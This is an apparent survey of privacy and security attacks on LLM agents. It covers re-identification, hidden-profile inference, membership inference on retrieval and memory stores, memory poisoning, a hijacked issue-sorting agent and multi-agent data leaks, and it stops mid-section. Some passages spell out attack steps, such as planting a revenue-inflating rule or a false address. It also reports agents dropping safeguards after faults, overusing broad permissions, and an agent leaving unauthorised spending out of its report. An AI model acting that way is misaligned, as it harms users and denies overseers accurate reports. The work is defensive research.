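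A prompt forbidding re-identification produced the lowest average re-identification rate, 22%, but its effect varied widely between models. The rate for GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 95% to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 43% to 48%. Even agents that obeyed often worked out who the person was and withheld only the name. Among responses that gave no name, 37% came after a search had already returned it, and 58% still described the person in detail. One agent wrote that it was withholding the identity, then described a research fellow in biochemical engineering at two named institutions. Some agents also put the person's real name into their search queries, where the search provider could read it. A check of the final answer misses this, just as it misses a secret in a web request.

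### When every source was public

In many of these cases, nobody broke a rule. The interviews were public, the scientists' papers were public, and the agent only read both.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains how this can still violate someone's privacy. The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, so a fact doesn't have to be secret to be private. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which applies the theory to agents, lists the five features that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms for sharing the information). A flow violates privacy when it departs from the norms of the context the information came from. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about symptoms in confidence, but if the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information reaches a new recipient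 and the doctor breaks the terms.

Suppose a scientist tells an interviewer how they use AI, on the understanding that the publisher will remove their name. The scientist also publishes papers under their own name. If an agent links the interview to the papers for the scientist's employer, the employer learns which member of staff made the candid remarks, although the scientist had agreed only to their anonymous publication. By Nissenbaum's test, this is a violation even though both sources were public. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) similarly concludes that an assessment of AI memory has to consider both whether access was legitimate and whether someone later used the information, or drew an inference from it, across a contextual boundary. Long before agents existed, Nissenbaum remarked that people can make something valuable out of "worthless bits of information", as quoted in *Countering Privacy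 Nihilism* (2025).

The opposing view is that an agent that connects public facts reveals only what a patient reader could have found. Someone who publishes a fact can't control what readers conclude from it, and journalists, historians and fraud investigators connect facts for a living. Lermen and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that their models used the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise.

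This view is convincing when a person has published all the facts under their own name, as a company director does in a business register. It is much weaker for the interview. An unnamed scientist's statements and a named scientist's papers were public, but the fact that they were the same person was not. The promise of anonymity was meant to keep that link private.

Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous users relied on "practical obscurity", the assumption that unmasking people was possible but too expensive to do widely. At $1 to $4 per account, an attacker could try to unmask 10,000 accounts for $10,000 to $40,000. Accepting an occasional investigation by hand doesn't automatically mean accepting attempts on that scale.

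Contextual integrity also has weaknesses. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that a theory based on established norms can't condemn a harmful practice once it has become established, and that it fails to explain many of the violations that AI inference causes. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent may work across many contexts at once, which makes it hard to say in advance which norms apply. Researchers disagree about whether to revise the theory, supplement it or replace it. The theory gives a clear answer about the interview because the terms were explicit. Fewer established norms cover what an agent infers from its memory of a user, so asking who could be hurt, and how, may be more useful in that case.

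### Reading a hidden profile from an agent's choices

Many personal agents condense what they know about a user into a profile, which guides their later decisions. An outsider who can't read the profile or the conversations behind it may still be able to work out what it contains. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, demonstrated this in September with an attack called UMPeek. The observer is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a supplier or a colleague of the user. They send ordinary requests, never ask about the agent's memory, and see only its replies and visible actions. The attack works as follows:

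1. The observer makes a request that leaves a choice open, such as asking for a restaurant without mentioning diet. If the agent recommends vegetarian places, its profile may record that the user is vegetarian.
2. The observer repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs.
3. The observer changes the task, for example by asking the agent to arrange catering, again without mentioning diet. Vegetarian catering supports the guess, while a meat-heavy menu contradicts it.
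4. The observer keeps only those guesses that some visible choice supports and none contradicts.

The researchers scored the attack with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if most of the guesses are right and they cover most of the facts in the profile. In tests on three memory systems, with at most 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.62, while the best of seven other attacks scored 0.10. Many of the other attacks try to make a system reveal stored text, which was not accessible in these tests.

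Most of UMPeek's success came from choosing each request based on the previous answers. On a smaller sample, it scored 0.65, while a fixed list of about the same number of requests scored 0.28. The first reply alone revealed almost nothing (0.003), so a tester who examined single replies would have seen little to worry about.

The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, where it scored 0.50 within three requests and the best rival attack scored 0.18. The test was small, with 20 facts per service from invented users, and the margins of error overlapped for Google's service. It also covered only facts that the service had kept, so it doesn't show how much an observer could recover of everything a user says.

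With two defences that screened each reply for private information, the attack still recovered about 65% and 90% as much as it did with no defence. A third defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without the profile, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It reduced recovery to roughly 40% of the undefended level, but no setting both stopped the attack and kept the agent as useful as before. The vegetarian recommendation is both helpful and revealing because it draws on the profile, so a designer can't remove the leak without losing some personalisation.

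### Finding out whether a document is in the store

Many agents answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the context window. An outsider who already has a copy of a document can try to learn whether the store also contains it. The presence of a particular contract in a company's files can be a secret even if the outsider knows what the contract says.

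In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) test whether a particular document is in an agent's store by asking five ordinary questions about its contents. A system can easily recognise and refuse a direct question about whether it holds the document. Each question includes a short summary of the document so that the search is likely to find it. A language model then checks whether the document supports any sentence in each answer. An answer with a supported sentence adds one point, an "I don't know" subtracts one, and the total is divided by the number of questions. Four supported answers and one "I don't know" therefore give a score of (4 − 1) / 5, or 0.6. The attacker concludes that the document is in the store if the score is above a chosen threshold.

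Researchers usually summarise the performance of such attacks by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen document from the store scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

An attack can have a high AUC and still be useless in practice, because an attacker who wants to act on a result needs few false alarms. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) and most similar work therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this is the share of stored documents the attack catches while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, their attack had an AUC of 0.991 and caught 90.6% of stored documents at that rate. An older attack based on yes-or-no questions had an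 AUC of 0.915 but caught none.

The likely reason is that five yes-or-no answers allow only a few different scores, so many documents tie. If more than 1% of outside documents get the top score, even the strictest threshold wrongly flags more than 1% of them. A test on chat memory in *MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) supports this explanation. The same older attack had an AUC of 0.97 but caught nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding token probabilities to its score, which break ties, left the AUC unchanged but raised the share it caught to 26%.

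Even a 1% false-positive rate may be too high if few of the candidates are in the store. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 patient records, of which 100 are in the store. At the rates above, the attack would correctly flag about 91 records and wrongly flag 99, so more than half of the flagged records would not be in the store.

Other attacks look for different signals:

- Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *E-MIA*, turn the document into an exam of 28 true-or-false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, and use the agent's mark as the score.
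- Kulkarni and colleagues study a service that retrieves worked examples to help it answer questions about a text. They send a question with only the beginning of its text. A correct answer suggests that the service found the rest in its own store, and the earlier the text breaks off, the stronger the evidence.
- Chen and colleagues test whether a chat agent's memory contains a particular statement. They ask five questions about its details and follow each with a question such as "how do you know?". An agent with the statement in memory can cite it, while one that is guessing from related memories tends to say that something is likely. Without the follow-ups, the attack caught nothing at a 1% false-positive rate.

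| Target | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store, 5 questions | 0.76–0.99 | 31–91% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Document store, 28 questions | 0.98–1.00 | 91–99.8% | Guan and colleagues |
| Worked examples from news articles | 0.86–0.89 | 27–36% | Kulkarni and colleagues |
| Chat memory, 5 questions | 0.97–1.00 | 45–91% | Chen and colleagues |

The ranges cover different models and collections. For comparison, the best attack on a model's training data in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) had an AUC of only 0.68. Training combines each document with many others in the model's weights, whereas a retrieved document is in the context window when the model writes its answer.

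All four studies attacked small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, but more capable models may leak just as much or more. Nguyen and colleagues' attack worked worst on the smallest model they tested and best on the largest. An attacker can most easily tell whether an agent has a document if the agent answers accurately when it has the document and admits not knowing otherwise.

The chat memory attack applies in narrower circumstances. Such a memory normally serves one user, so the attacker must be able to talk to someone else's agent. The attacker must also already have the exact statement to test.

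Defences have had mixed results. Rewriting the questions and answers barely affected the exam attack. In one test, telling a chat agent not to confirm or deny its memories reduced the share that the attack identified only from 72% to 69%. A language model used as a detector flagged about 6% of Nguyen and colleagues' questions, and another detector flagged more of them but also flagged up to 88% of harmless questions. Kulkarni and colleagues had more success with a method that answers each question several times from different examples and combines the answers, so no single example has much influence. In most cases this lowered the share that attacks identified, by up to a factor of five.

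### What an observer can learn from a fixed-function API

The order API gives an observer much less to watch because it keeps no profile of its users, makes no recommendations and can't search the web for the person behind an order number. It can still reveal whether an order exists if it returns different errors for a stranger's order and a non-existent one. This kind of leak, called membership inference, is older than LLM agents. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), which extends it to typed outputs, traces it to attacks by Reza Shokri and colleagues on the lists of probabilities that a classifier returned.

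The shop can close its leak by returning the same error in both cases, and honest customers lose almost nothing. A document agent can't do the same, because it would be useless if it gave the same answer with or without the relevant document.

Personalised results can also reveal private information through a narrow interface. If a restaurant app sorted a fixed list according to its user's profile, anyone who saw the list might guess the user's diet. But the list would be their only evidence, and the user might just live near several vegetarian restaurants. With an agent, the observer can go on to ask for catering suggestions, then for a recipe or a birthday present, until only one explanation fits the answers.

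## How attackers plant false data that an agent later trusts

An attacker can poison the data an agent relies on. The false or hostile content may sit in a document the agent retrieves, a database field it queries, or notes it saves to memory and reads in later sessions.

Poisoning can overlap with prompt injection, but a false fact need not contain any instruction. In one test from *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted a short exchange in an assistant's memory stating that the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number was 20. A filter that looks for commands would miss this because the exchange contains none. In other cases, the attacker uses an injection to plant the false data. For example, a web page might tell the agent to save a false preference, which then causes harm after the page is gone.

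Tampering with training data changes the model's weights, so it can affect everyone who uses the model, and the developer may have to retrain it. A poisoned record, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged, and deleting the record and any copies removes the effect. In tests of data agents by Wang and colleagues, the attacker could not change the weights or the system's code or policies, and had to work through uploaded data and ordinary questions.

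### A wrong revenue figure, step by step

One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a planted rule that inflates a company's revenue. In practice it might work like this:

1. An outside supplier uploads a file of reporting notes to a company's shared data. One line states that revenue figures need multiplying by 1.5.
2. The file sits among the company's other documents, and nothing happens for weeks.
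3. An analyst who has never dealt with the supplier asks the agent for total revenue.
4. The agent finds the revenue column, whose description says to use the amounts as stored. It also retrieves the supplier's file.
5. The two sources conflict, and nobody has told the agent which one takes priority. It follows the file.
6. The true total is $40 million, and the analyst receives a figure of $60 million.

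The analyst was allowed to see the data, and the agent's query was valid. An auditor who checked the revenue table would find every row correct, because the error is in the calculation.

### What an API with validated fields would stop

Suppose the supplier could send data only through a fixed-function API that accepts a product code from a list, a quantity from 1 to 1,000 and a date. The API has no field for reporting notes. The code that adds up revenue reads only the amounts column, so text elsewhere in the database can't change the formula.

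False values would still pass validation, which confirms only that a value has the right type and falls in the right range. A supplier who delivered 50 units can report 500, and a customer can enter a real address that belongs to someone else. Karunanidhi argues that no scanner can tell a false statement from a true one without knowledge from outside the text, and the same applies to a number in a field. A developer can supply some of that knowledge, for instance by comparing each reported delivery with the purchase order, but has to build a separate check for each kind of value.

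The API does limit how far one falsehood spreads. At $20 a unit, the false quantity adds $9,000 to one invoice, whereas the planted rule added $20 million because it changed how the agent treated every row.

### Planted documents and planted fields

Wang and colleagues tested four ways of planting false evidence, with 25 attacks each. An attack succeeded if the agent's answer came within 10% of the attacker's chosen figure.

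| Where the false content sits | Databricks | BigQuery | Four open-source agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document that contradicts the table data | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
| A forged policy file | 80% | 88% | 8–68% |
| A file that the agent converts and adds to the data | 44% | not tested | 8–76% |
| Notes and descriptions in database fields | 24% | 8% | 0–40% |

The attacker leaves the real policy file alone and uploads a forged one that looks more recent and complete. This exploits the agent's tendency to prefer the newer or more detailed-looking of two conflicting policies.

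False notes in database fields misled agents much less often, mainly because agents often didn't read them. Column descriptions and comments are stored beside the data, and an agent can answer an ordinary question without fetching them. Many agents probably never saw the false note, so the low success rates don't show that they are sceptical of fields. BigQuery's agent received the planted documents as plain text, because the researchers wanted to test how it chose between sources separately from how well it extracted text from files. The 84% and 88% success rates therefore apply when the agent already has the document. Success would be rarer wherever a search failed to return it.

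The results don't show a general preference for documents either. In tests of the open-source agent DB-GPT with four models, planted documents succeeded 52% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 8% to 12% with the other three. The success rate of forged policies varied less, from 28% to 44%. A few kinds of attack worked with all four models, including rules that capped large values at a threshold. Statisticians sometimes cap values for good reasons, so even a careful model has little reason to reject such a rule.

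### From optimised poison to plain statements

Early attacks on document stores and memory needed more skill or access. In Karunanidhi's summary, PoisonedRAG optimised its false texts against the search system and succeeded about 90% of the time with five texts per question. AgentPoison planted examples that a trigger phrase would retrieve. MINJA needed no access to the memory, but the attacker had to talk to the agent. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that an outsider rarely has access to the memory or the agent. Later research has therefore concentrated on content that agents read while working, such as emails and web pages.

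Karunanidhi's attack also used no optimisation. For each of 120 questions about a user's past conversations, a model wrote, in a single attempt, a plausible wrong answer and three short exchanges stating it. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the assistant's memory store but cut the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%.

The attack worked because the false memories reused the wording of the questions. The system retrieved the 15 memories most similar to each question. On average, three of the 15 were false, so it retrieved nearly every planted memory. A false memory ranked first for every question. The system screened each memory before saving it but rejected none of the 360 false statements. In a separate test, the same screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections.

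An attacker would need to guess what users will ask, which is easier when the assistant has a narrow purpose. The experiment tested only one memory system, made by Karunanidhi's own company, which had no reason to exaggerate the failure. Accuracy fell partly because the model declined to answer some questions, so the drop overstates how often it gave the attacker's false answer.

### How one interaction affects later sessions

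A context window normally disappears when a session ends, and an injected instruction disappears with it. Memory removes that limit. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which content gets into an agent's memory:

- Text that the agent reads tells it to save something.
- The developer's instructions tell the agent to save anything important, and the agent judges that a piece of outside content qualifies.
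- The context window fills up, and the agent saves a summary that mixes trusted and untrusted material.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any step that an attacker contributed.

Only the first needs a command. In the second, an attacker can present a false fact as useful background. The fourth can get worse over time, because an agent that refines its procedures may treat each error-free run as evidence that every step is right. Dash and colleagues tested two agents and measured an average attack success rate of about 50%.

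False data planted in one conversation can also harm another user. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. The attacker sent an agent a Discord message containing a fake conversation history, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. Another user then asked the agent on X to transfer some cryptocurrency. Because the agent used one memory for both services, it retrieved the fake history and sent the cryptocurrency to the attacker's address on a test network.

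Patlan and colleagues compared false memories with prompt injections on 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks. On the strongest model they tested, prompt injection almost never worked, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. They put the false memories directly into the text the agent retrieved, so this figure measures how often the agent acted on them and excludes the difficulty of planting them. The models are now old, but a plausible cause of the gap may also apply to newer ones. Developers train models to resist instructions in web pages, whereas a memory looks like something the user has already approved.

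An outsider can plant a false memory with an email. In one of Torres and colleagues' examples, an email gives the attacker's address as a colleague's new one. The agent saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. Across five types of agent, about 98% of the planted content reached memory and about 60% later affected the agent's behaviour.

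### Writing, retrieving and using a false memory

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of this kind of attack separately. They used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory about the user, and hid text in the document meant to make the model save that memory. Of the false memories, 200 were about actions, such as where to upload files. When the model itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the false memories about actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%.

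The surrounding software explains part of that difference. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude's or Gemini's products. Claude was still fairly resistant to false memories about actions in more permissive set-ups, so its training probably helped too.

The software retrieved the false memory for 94% to 98% of related requests and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once a model had the memory and a related request, it acted on the memory in 60% to 89% of cases. The overall risk is the product of the rates at which false memories are saved, retrieved and acted on. When separate software managed the memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended up with 5.5% of the false memories, which gives an overall risk of about 3% (5.5% × 94% × 60%), compared with 66% for the most vulnerable model. Claude's advantage therefore came almost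 entirely from not saving the false memory.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 planted the intended memory on each. They had chosen attacks that already worked, so this confirms that the problem exists in real products but is weak evidence of how often an average attempt would succeed.

### How long the poison lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark, from November, tests how a single poisoned tool result affects many later tasks. It runs GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems on 93 sequences of related tasks, which average between eight and nine sessions each. The attacker alters one tool result in the first session and then does nothing more. The benchmark tests plain attack text first, then text that another model has refined for each memory system.

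| Memory system | Saved (plain text) | Retrieved in later tasks (plain text) | Runs with a later attack, plain → refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% → 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% → 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% → 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% → 40% |

Four of the systems saved nearly all the poisoned data, so most of the differences arose after storage. Graphiti, for example, stored the poisoned data but often returned only short facts about how things were related, which didn't include it. Mem0 extracts facts before saving, and that step seems to have discarded some of the attacks.

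Testing only the first session would have missed much of the danger. With Graphiti, the refined text caused the attacker's action in 4% of first sessions, but in at least one later session in 30% of runs. Some of the increase is because the attack had several chances to work in later sessions, but it would also have those chances against a company's agent.

In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, which mixed four kinds of work, the attack faded over time in four of the systems but not in Letta. More than 30 sessions later, it still succeeded in about 15% of Letta's tasks, probably because Letta always keeps a core set of notes in the context window. But when the researchers first filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, no later attacks succeeded against Letta, while 45% of Memora's runs still had at least one successful attack. A company therefore can't tell which memory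 system is safe by testing them only when empty.

### Recording where each item came from

A record of where a memory came from may help expose a false statement when its text gives no sign that it is false. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a record that can include which agent created the memory, the channel it arrived through, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. An investigator can then find everything a compromised agent wrote. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), OWASP already recommends tracking origins, and trust scores based on the text are easy to manipulate because confident wording earns a high score.

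Karunanidhi tested whether origin could help an agent choose between conflicting memories. The system ranked memories by a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

The user's own conversations had a trust value of 0.7, and content from untrusted channels had a value of 0. A false memory from an untrusted channel therefore outranks a true one from the user's conversations if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ, where wₜ and wₛ are the weights for trust and similarity. The product's default weights were 0.15 and 0.60, which gave a threshold of 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect.

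Raising the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowering the other weight to 0.45 moved the threshold to 0.544, and accuracy recovered from 30% to 47.5%. But the new weights excluded true information from untrusted channels. When Karunanidhi labelled the correct evidence as untrusted and planted no false memories, accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. This was a deliberately extreme case, but many agents depend on outside emails and web pages. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved memories that can come from untrusted channels, though nobody has tested this yet.

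A stricter approach lets the agent read untrusted memories but not act on them alone. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, permanently records each item's origin when the agent saves it. If an untrusted memory would determine something important, such as who receives a payment, the software blocks the action unless two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user approves that specific action.

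An agent can lose track of where an item came from. It may summarise a hostile web page in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat the attacker's text, or several planted items may appear to confirm each other. In Louck's system, anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted, and further untrusted items don't count as confirmation. Across eight models, attacks that used these methods succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that scored the text and 47% against one that traced how each item was derived. None succeeded against Louck's system, which still allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. A model checker found no violations in the 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system.

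Of the remedies, this one has the strongest test result, but it depends on the system labeling each channel correctly. An attacker who takes over a trusted source can still cause trouble, although requiring two sources reduces the risk. The remedy also restricts only actions, so the analyst in the revenue example would still receive the $60 million figure, ideally with a note about where the rule came from.

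### Setting an order of precedence

The company could address that example with an explicit order of precedence, in which definitions approved by its finance department override any uploaded file. The agent could also report the conflict instead of resolving it silently. A fixed-function revenue report has such an order built in because its developer chose which column to read.

Wang and colleagues recommend an explicit ranking of sources but did not test it. The ranking would have to rely on a record of who supplied each document, since the forged policies succeeded by looking newer and more complete. It also would not settle whether an agent should trust a low-ranked source when no other source covers the question, and an agent that ignored all low-ranked sources would be less useful.

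### Expiry and review

Deleting old memories limits how long poisoned data can last, but the agent may copy the data into newer entries first. In the *MemoryDojo* tests with refined text, 37% to 63% of the sessions in which poisoned data resurfaced included entries the agent had created or altered after the original attack. If each copy got a new expiry date, the poisoned data could outlast any time limit. To prevent this, copies would need to keep the original's expiry date, as they keep its untrusted label in Louck's system.

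*Forget to Improve* (2026) comes closest to testing expiry. It gave small models a limited memory and removed the least valuable entries. Scoring entries by usefulness alone did not help, because the false entries looked useful, and attacks still succeeded about 80% of the time. When the score also took each entry's origin into account, no attacks succeeded. False entries already in memory fell to about a fifth of their earlier level within three rounds, while genuine entries stayed. Some attacks worked again when attackers forged an entry's origin.

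Software can also review memories as the agent saves or retrieves them. Torres and colleagues tested saving rules at three levels of strictness, with and without a check at retrieval, and report a large drop in successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. Pulipaka and colleagues had less consistent results with instructions telling models not to save memories from outside documents. With the best-optimised instructions, the share of false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs that Kimi K2.6 saved fell to 6.2%, but attacks adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%. The share stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

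Patlan and colleagues trained a small model on examples of false memories, which cut attack success from 85.1% to 1.7%. They tested only single-step tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the protection would hold in longer tasks.

None of these studies tested human review. Someone reading an agent's memory could delete an obviously strange instruction, but a colleague's new email address looks the same whether it is real or false. If the entry showed that the address came from an outside email, the reviewer would at least know to phone the colleague to confirm it.

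## How an agent is led to take actions nobody authorised

A planted note or a false memory can lead an agent to make payments, send emails or delete files, as well as give a wrong answer, because software carries out the agent's tool calls.

### From text to action

Suppose the shop gives its order agent tools for changing a delivery address, sending a replacement parcel and paying a refund. Each action then happens in five steps:

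1. The surrounding software lists the available tools in the context window, with a description of each and the arguments it needs. The replacement tool, for example, needs an order number and a reason.
2. The model selects a tool.
3. The model fills in the arguments, using anything in its context window.
4. The software checks the form of the call, for instance that the order number has eight digits.
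5. The software runs the call under the agent's account, with all the permissions of that account.

Suppose an attacker writes a delivery note for a stranger's order, stating that the laptop arrived broken and that the customer has moved. The agent looks up the order, changes the address and sends a replacement. Every call has the correct form, concerns a real order and uses a permission the shop meant the agent to have. An employee who reviewed any one of the calls would probably approve it, even though together they send the attacker a free laptop.

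The developer of a fixed-function service can test its sequence of actions in advance, but an agent composes a new sequence for each message, and usually nobody reviews it before it runs.

Hostile text is only one cause of unauthorised actions. Even with a filter that catches every injection, an agent may take such actions because its account has more permissions than the user's, or because it chooses badly after an error.

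### A hijacked goal

The developers of Cline, a coding tool, used an agent to sort issues, the problem reports that people filed in Cline's public code repository. As Willison (2026) explains in *Clinejection*, the agent ran whenever anyone opened an issue, its prompt included the issue's title, and its tools let it run commands and write files. An attacker could therefore write an instruction as the title and get the agent to follow it instead of sorting issues.

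The security researcher Adnan Khan published the flaw on February 9, 2026. Eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown attacker exploited it to release an unauthorised version of Cline.

### Permissions wider than the user's own

Many data agents connect to a database through one shared service account, which can read far more than most of their users are allowed to. Wang and colleagues give the example of an analyst who asks for a guide to every tax table, with sample rows. The agent opens a table of taxpayers' personal details that the analyst's own account could not open, and returns some of those details.

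This agent acted as a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, even though nobody hijacked it and it did what its user asked. The database can't block requests by user, because they all come from the same account.

Ordinary web applications also often use one database account for all their users, but their code contains a limited number of queries, and the developer can add a check on the user's identity to each one. An agent keeps writing new queries, so the developer can't add a check to each one in advance.

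### A wrong choice after an error

An agent can also drop a safeguard without reading any hostile text. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models with 12 kinds of task. Each task required a safeguard, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a report before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database. The researchers made the safeguard fail in some runs, caused random faults in others, and left everything working in the rest.

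If the scanner is down when an agent needs to scan a report before uploading it, the agent can try again, find another scanner, stop, or upload the report unscanned. An attacker who wants the report uploaded unscanned only has to make the scanner fail, for instance by using up a request quota that it shares with other programs.

Agents dropped the safeguard after a failure in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults (16.5%) and 9 of 247 with random faults (3.6%). The gap is partly because agents encountered faults at different rates in the two conditions. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so a user who checked only the result would not have noticed that the safeguard was dropped. An agent's own report may not reveal unauthorised actions either. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency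 without permission and left the spending out of its report.

Agents also skipped the safeguard in 33.5% of the runs in which nothing failed, compared with 49.4% under targeted faults. Some of these models did not reliably follow a written procedure even without an attack, and the attack made them less reliable. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a failure, but it worked without one from the start in 25 of its 36 targeted runs. DeepSeek Flash kept its safeguards in all 36 of its targeted runs.

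Clearer error messages did not reliably solve the problem. In a follow-up with four models, agents went ahead 68 times after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. A gate outside the model did work. It blocked any sensitive operation until the operation's safeguard had succeeded. In the test of this gate, the 288 runs without it had 97 losses of protection, and the 576 runs with it had none. Any working gate should achieve that, so the number of unfinished tasks is more informative. When safeguards failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks if the gate only blocked the operation, but 21 of 33 if it also returned instructions for proceeding safely.

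Ordinary software can fail in the same way. An administrator may configure a mail server to deliver messages unscanned when the virus scanner is down. But the server then does so every time, so a tester can discover this by switching the scanner off once.

Errors also lead agents to use more powerful tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could do the job. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open emails and files. The narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

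Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks without first trying every narrow one. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same tasks, with each tool labelled by its privilege level. The labels cut unnecessary use of broad tools by up to half. On most models, however, they mainly delayed the agent's switch to a broad tool until it had tried all the narrow ones. Labels worked better with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the best case, the share of tasks that an agent completed without a broad tool rose from 18.8%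 to 51.1%.

### How far a hijack spreads

Wang and colleagues also tried to hijack data agents and to waste their resources. As with their reconstruction attacks, they counted any unauthorised effect as a successful hijack. A resource attack succeeded if it used at least five times the tokens or time of a comparable harmless request.

| What the attacker does | Databricks | BigQuery | Four open-source agents |
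|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack: hides database commands in a data field | 0% | 24% | 0–48% |
| Hijack: hides program code in a data field | 0% | not tested | 16–68% |
| Hijack: prolongs a session until the agent neglects its policy | 0% | 24% | 0–64% |
| Hijack: plants a false claim of wider access rights | 0% | 0% | 24–56% |
| Waste: prompts one very expensive query | 24% | 12% | 4–60% |
| Waste: has two systems reconcile results that differ by design | 40% | not tested | 12–20% |
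| Waste: opens many unproductive lines of inquiry | 76% | 16% | 4–68% |
| Waste: draws the agent into a repetitive search | 80% | 0% | 0–56% |

Replacing the model did not remove the risk. In the open-source agent DB-GPT, switching from DeepSeek-V3.2 to GPT-5.2 cut the success rate of hidden code from 68% to 16% but raised that of hidden database commands from 24% to 48%.

In these rates, one bad answer counts the same as a compromised computer. For the open-source agents, the researchers therefore also recorded whether the effects of each hijack stayed within a single response or spread to the rest of the session, to the environment where the agent runs code, or to the host computer and network beyond it. They made 150 attempts on each agent, including the reconstruction attacks.

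DB-GPT runs code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the host computer. It blocked the smallest share of attacks of the four agents, 59.3%, and 17 attacks reached the sandbox, but none escaped it. DataInterpreter, which had an unreliable database connection, blocked 76%, but 14 attacks reached the host or beyond. In the other two agents, 4 and 7 attacks got that far. Attacks that reached the host or beyond could create scheduled jobs that kept repeating the attacker's action.

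The sandbox thus limited the damage from hijacks but did not make them less frequent. It also did not protect against effects inside the agent's own work. In DB-GPT, 28 attacks changed the agent's behaviour for the rest of the session.

### Wasting time and money

An attack can tie up a system's resources without breaking any rule. An analyst can legitimately ask an agent to compare every customer with every similar customer, and the agent may turn this into a query that occupies the database for hours.

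In the open-source agent LAMBDA, successful attacks that used computationally heavy queries took on average 46.2 times as long as normal requests. Eight attacks ran past the researchers' 30-minute limit. One query paired every row of a table with every row of another. Both tables had 13.8 million rows, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. LAMBDA couldn't cancel a query once it had started, so the agent stopped responding.

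Database administrators have long limited the time or resources a query can use, and such a limit would have stopped this query. It would do less against a long chain of light queries. Databricks blocked all the hijacks in the table, but attacks that drew it into endless searching worked about four times in five. A thorough analyst may also ask an agent to keep looking until it has found everything, so the agent can't simply refuse such requests.

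### When one agent misleads another

Some companies divide work among several agents. An orchestrator receives the user's request, delegates parts of it to specialised agents and combines their answers. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether an attacker could steal data through such a system.

The database agent could query a public table of employee data and a private table containing social security numbers. If the user had no right to the private table, the agent could not read it or detect that it existed. A separate notification agent sent emails.

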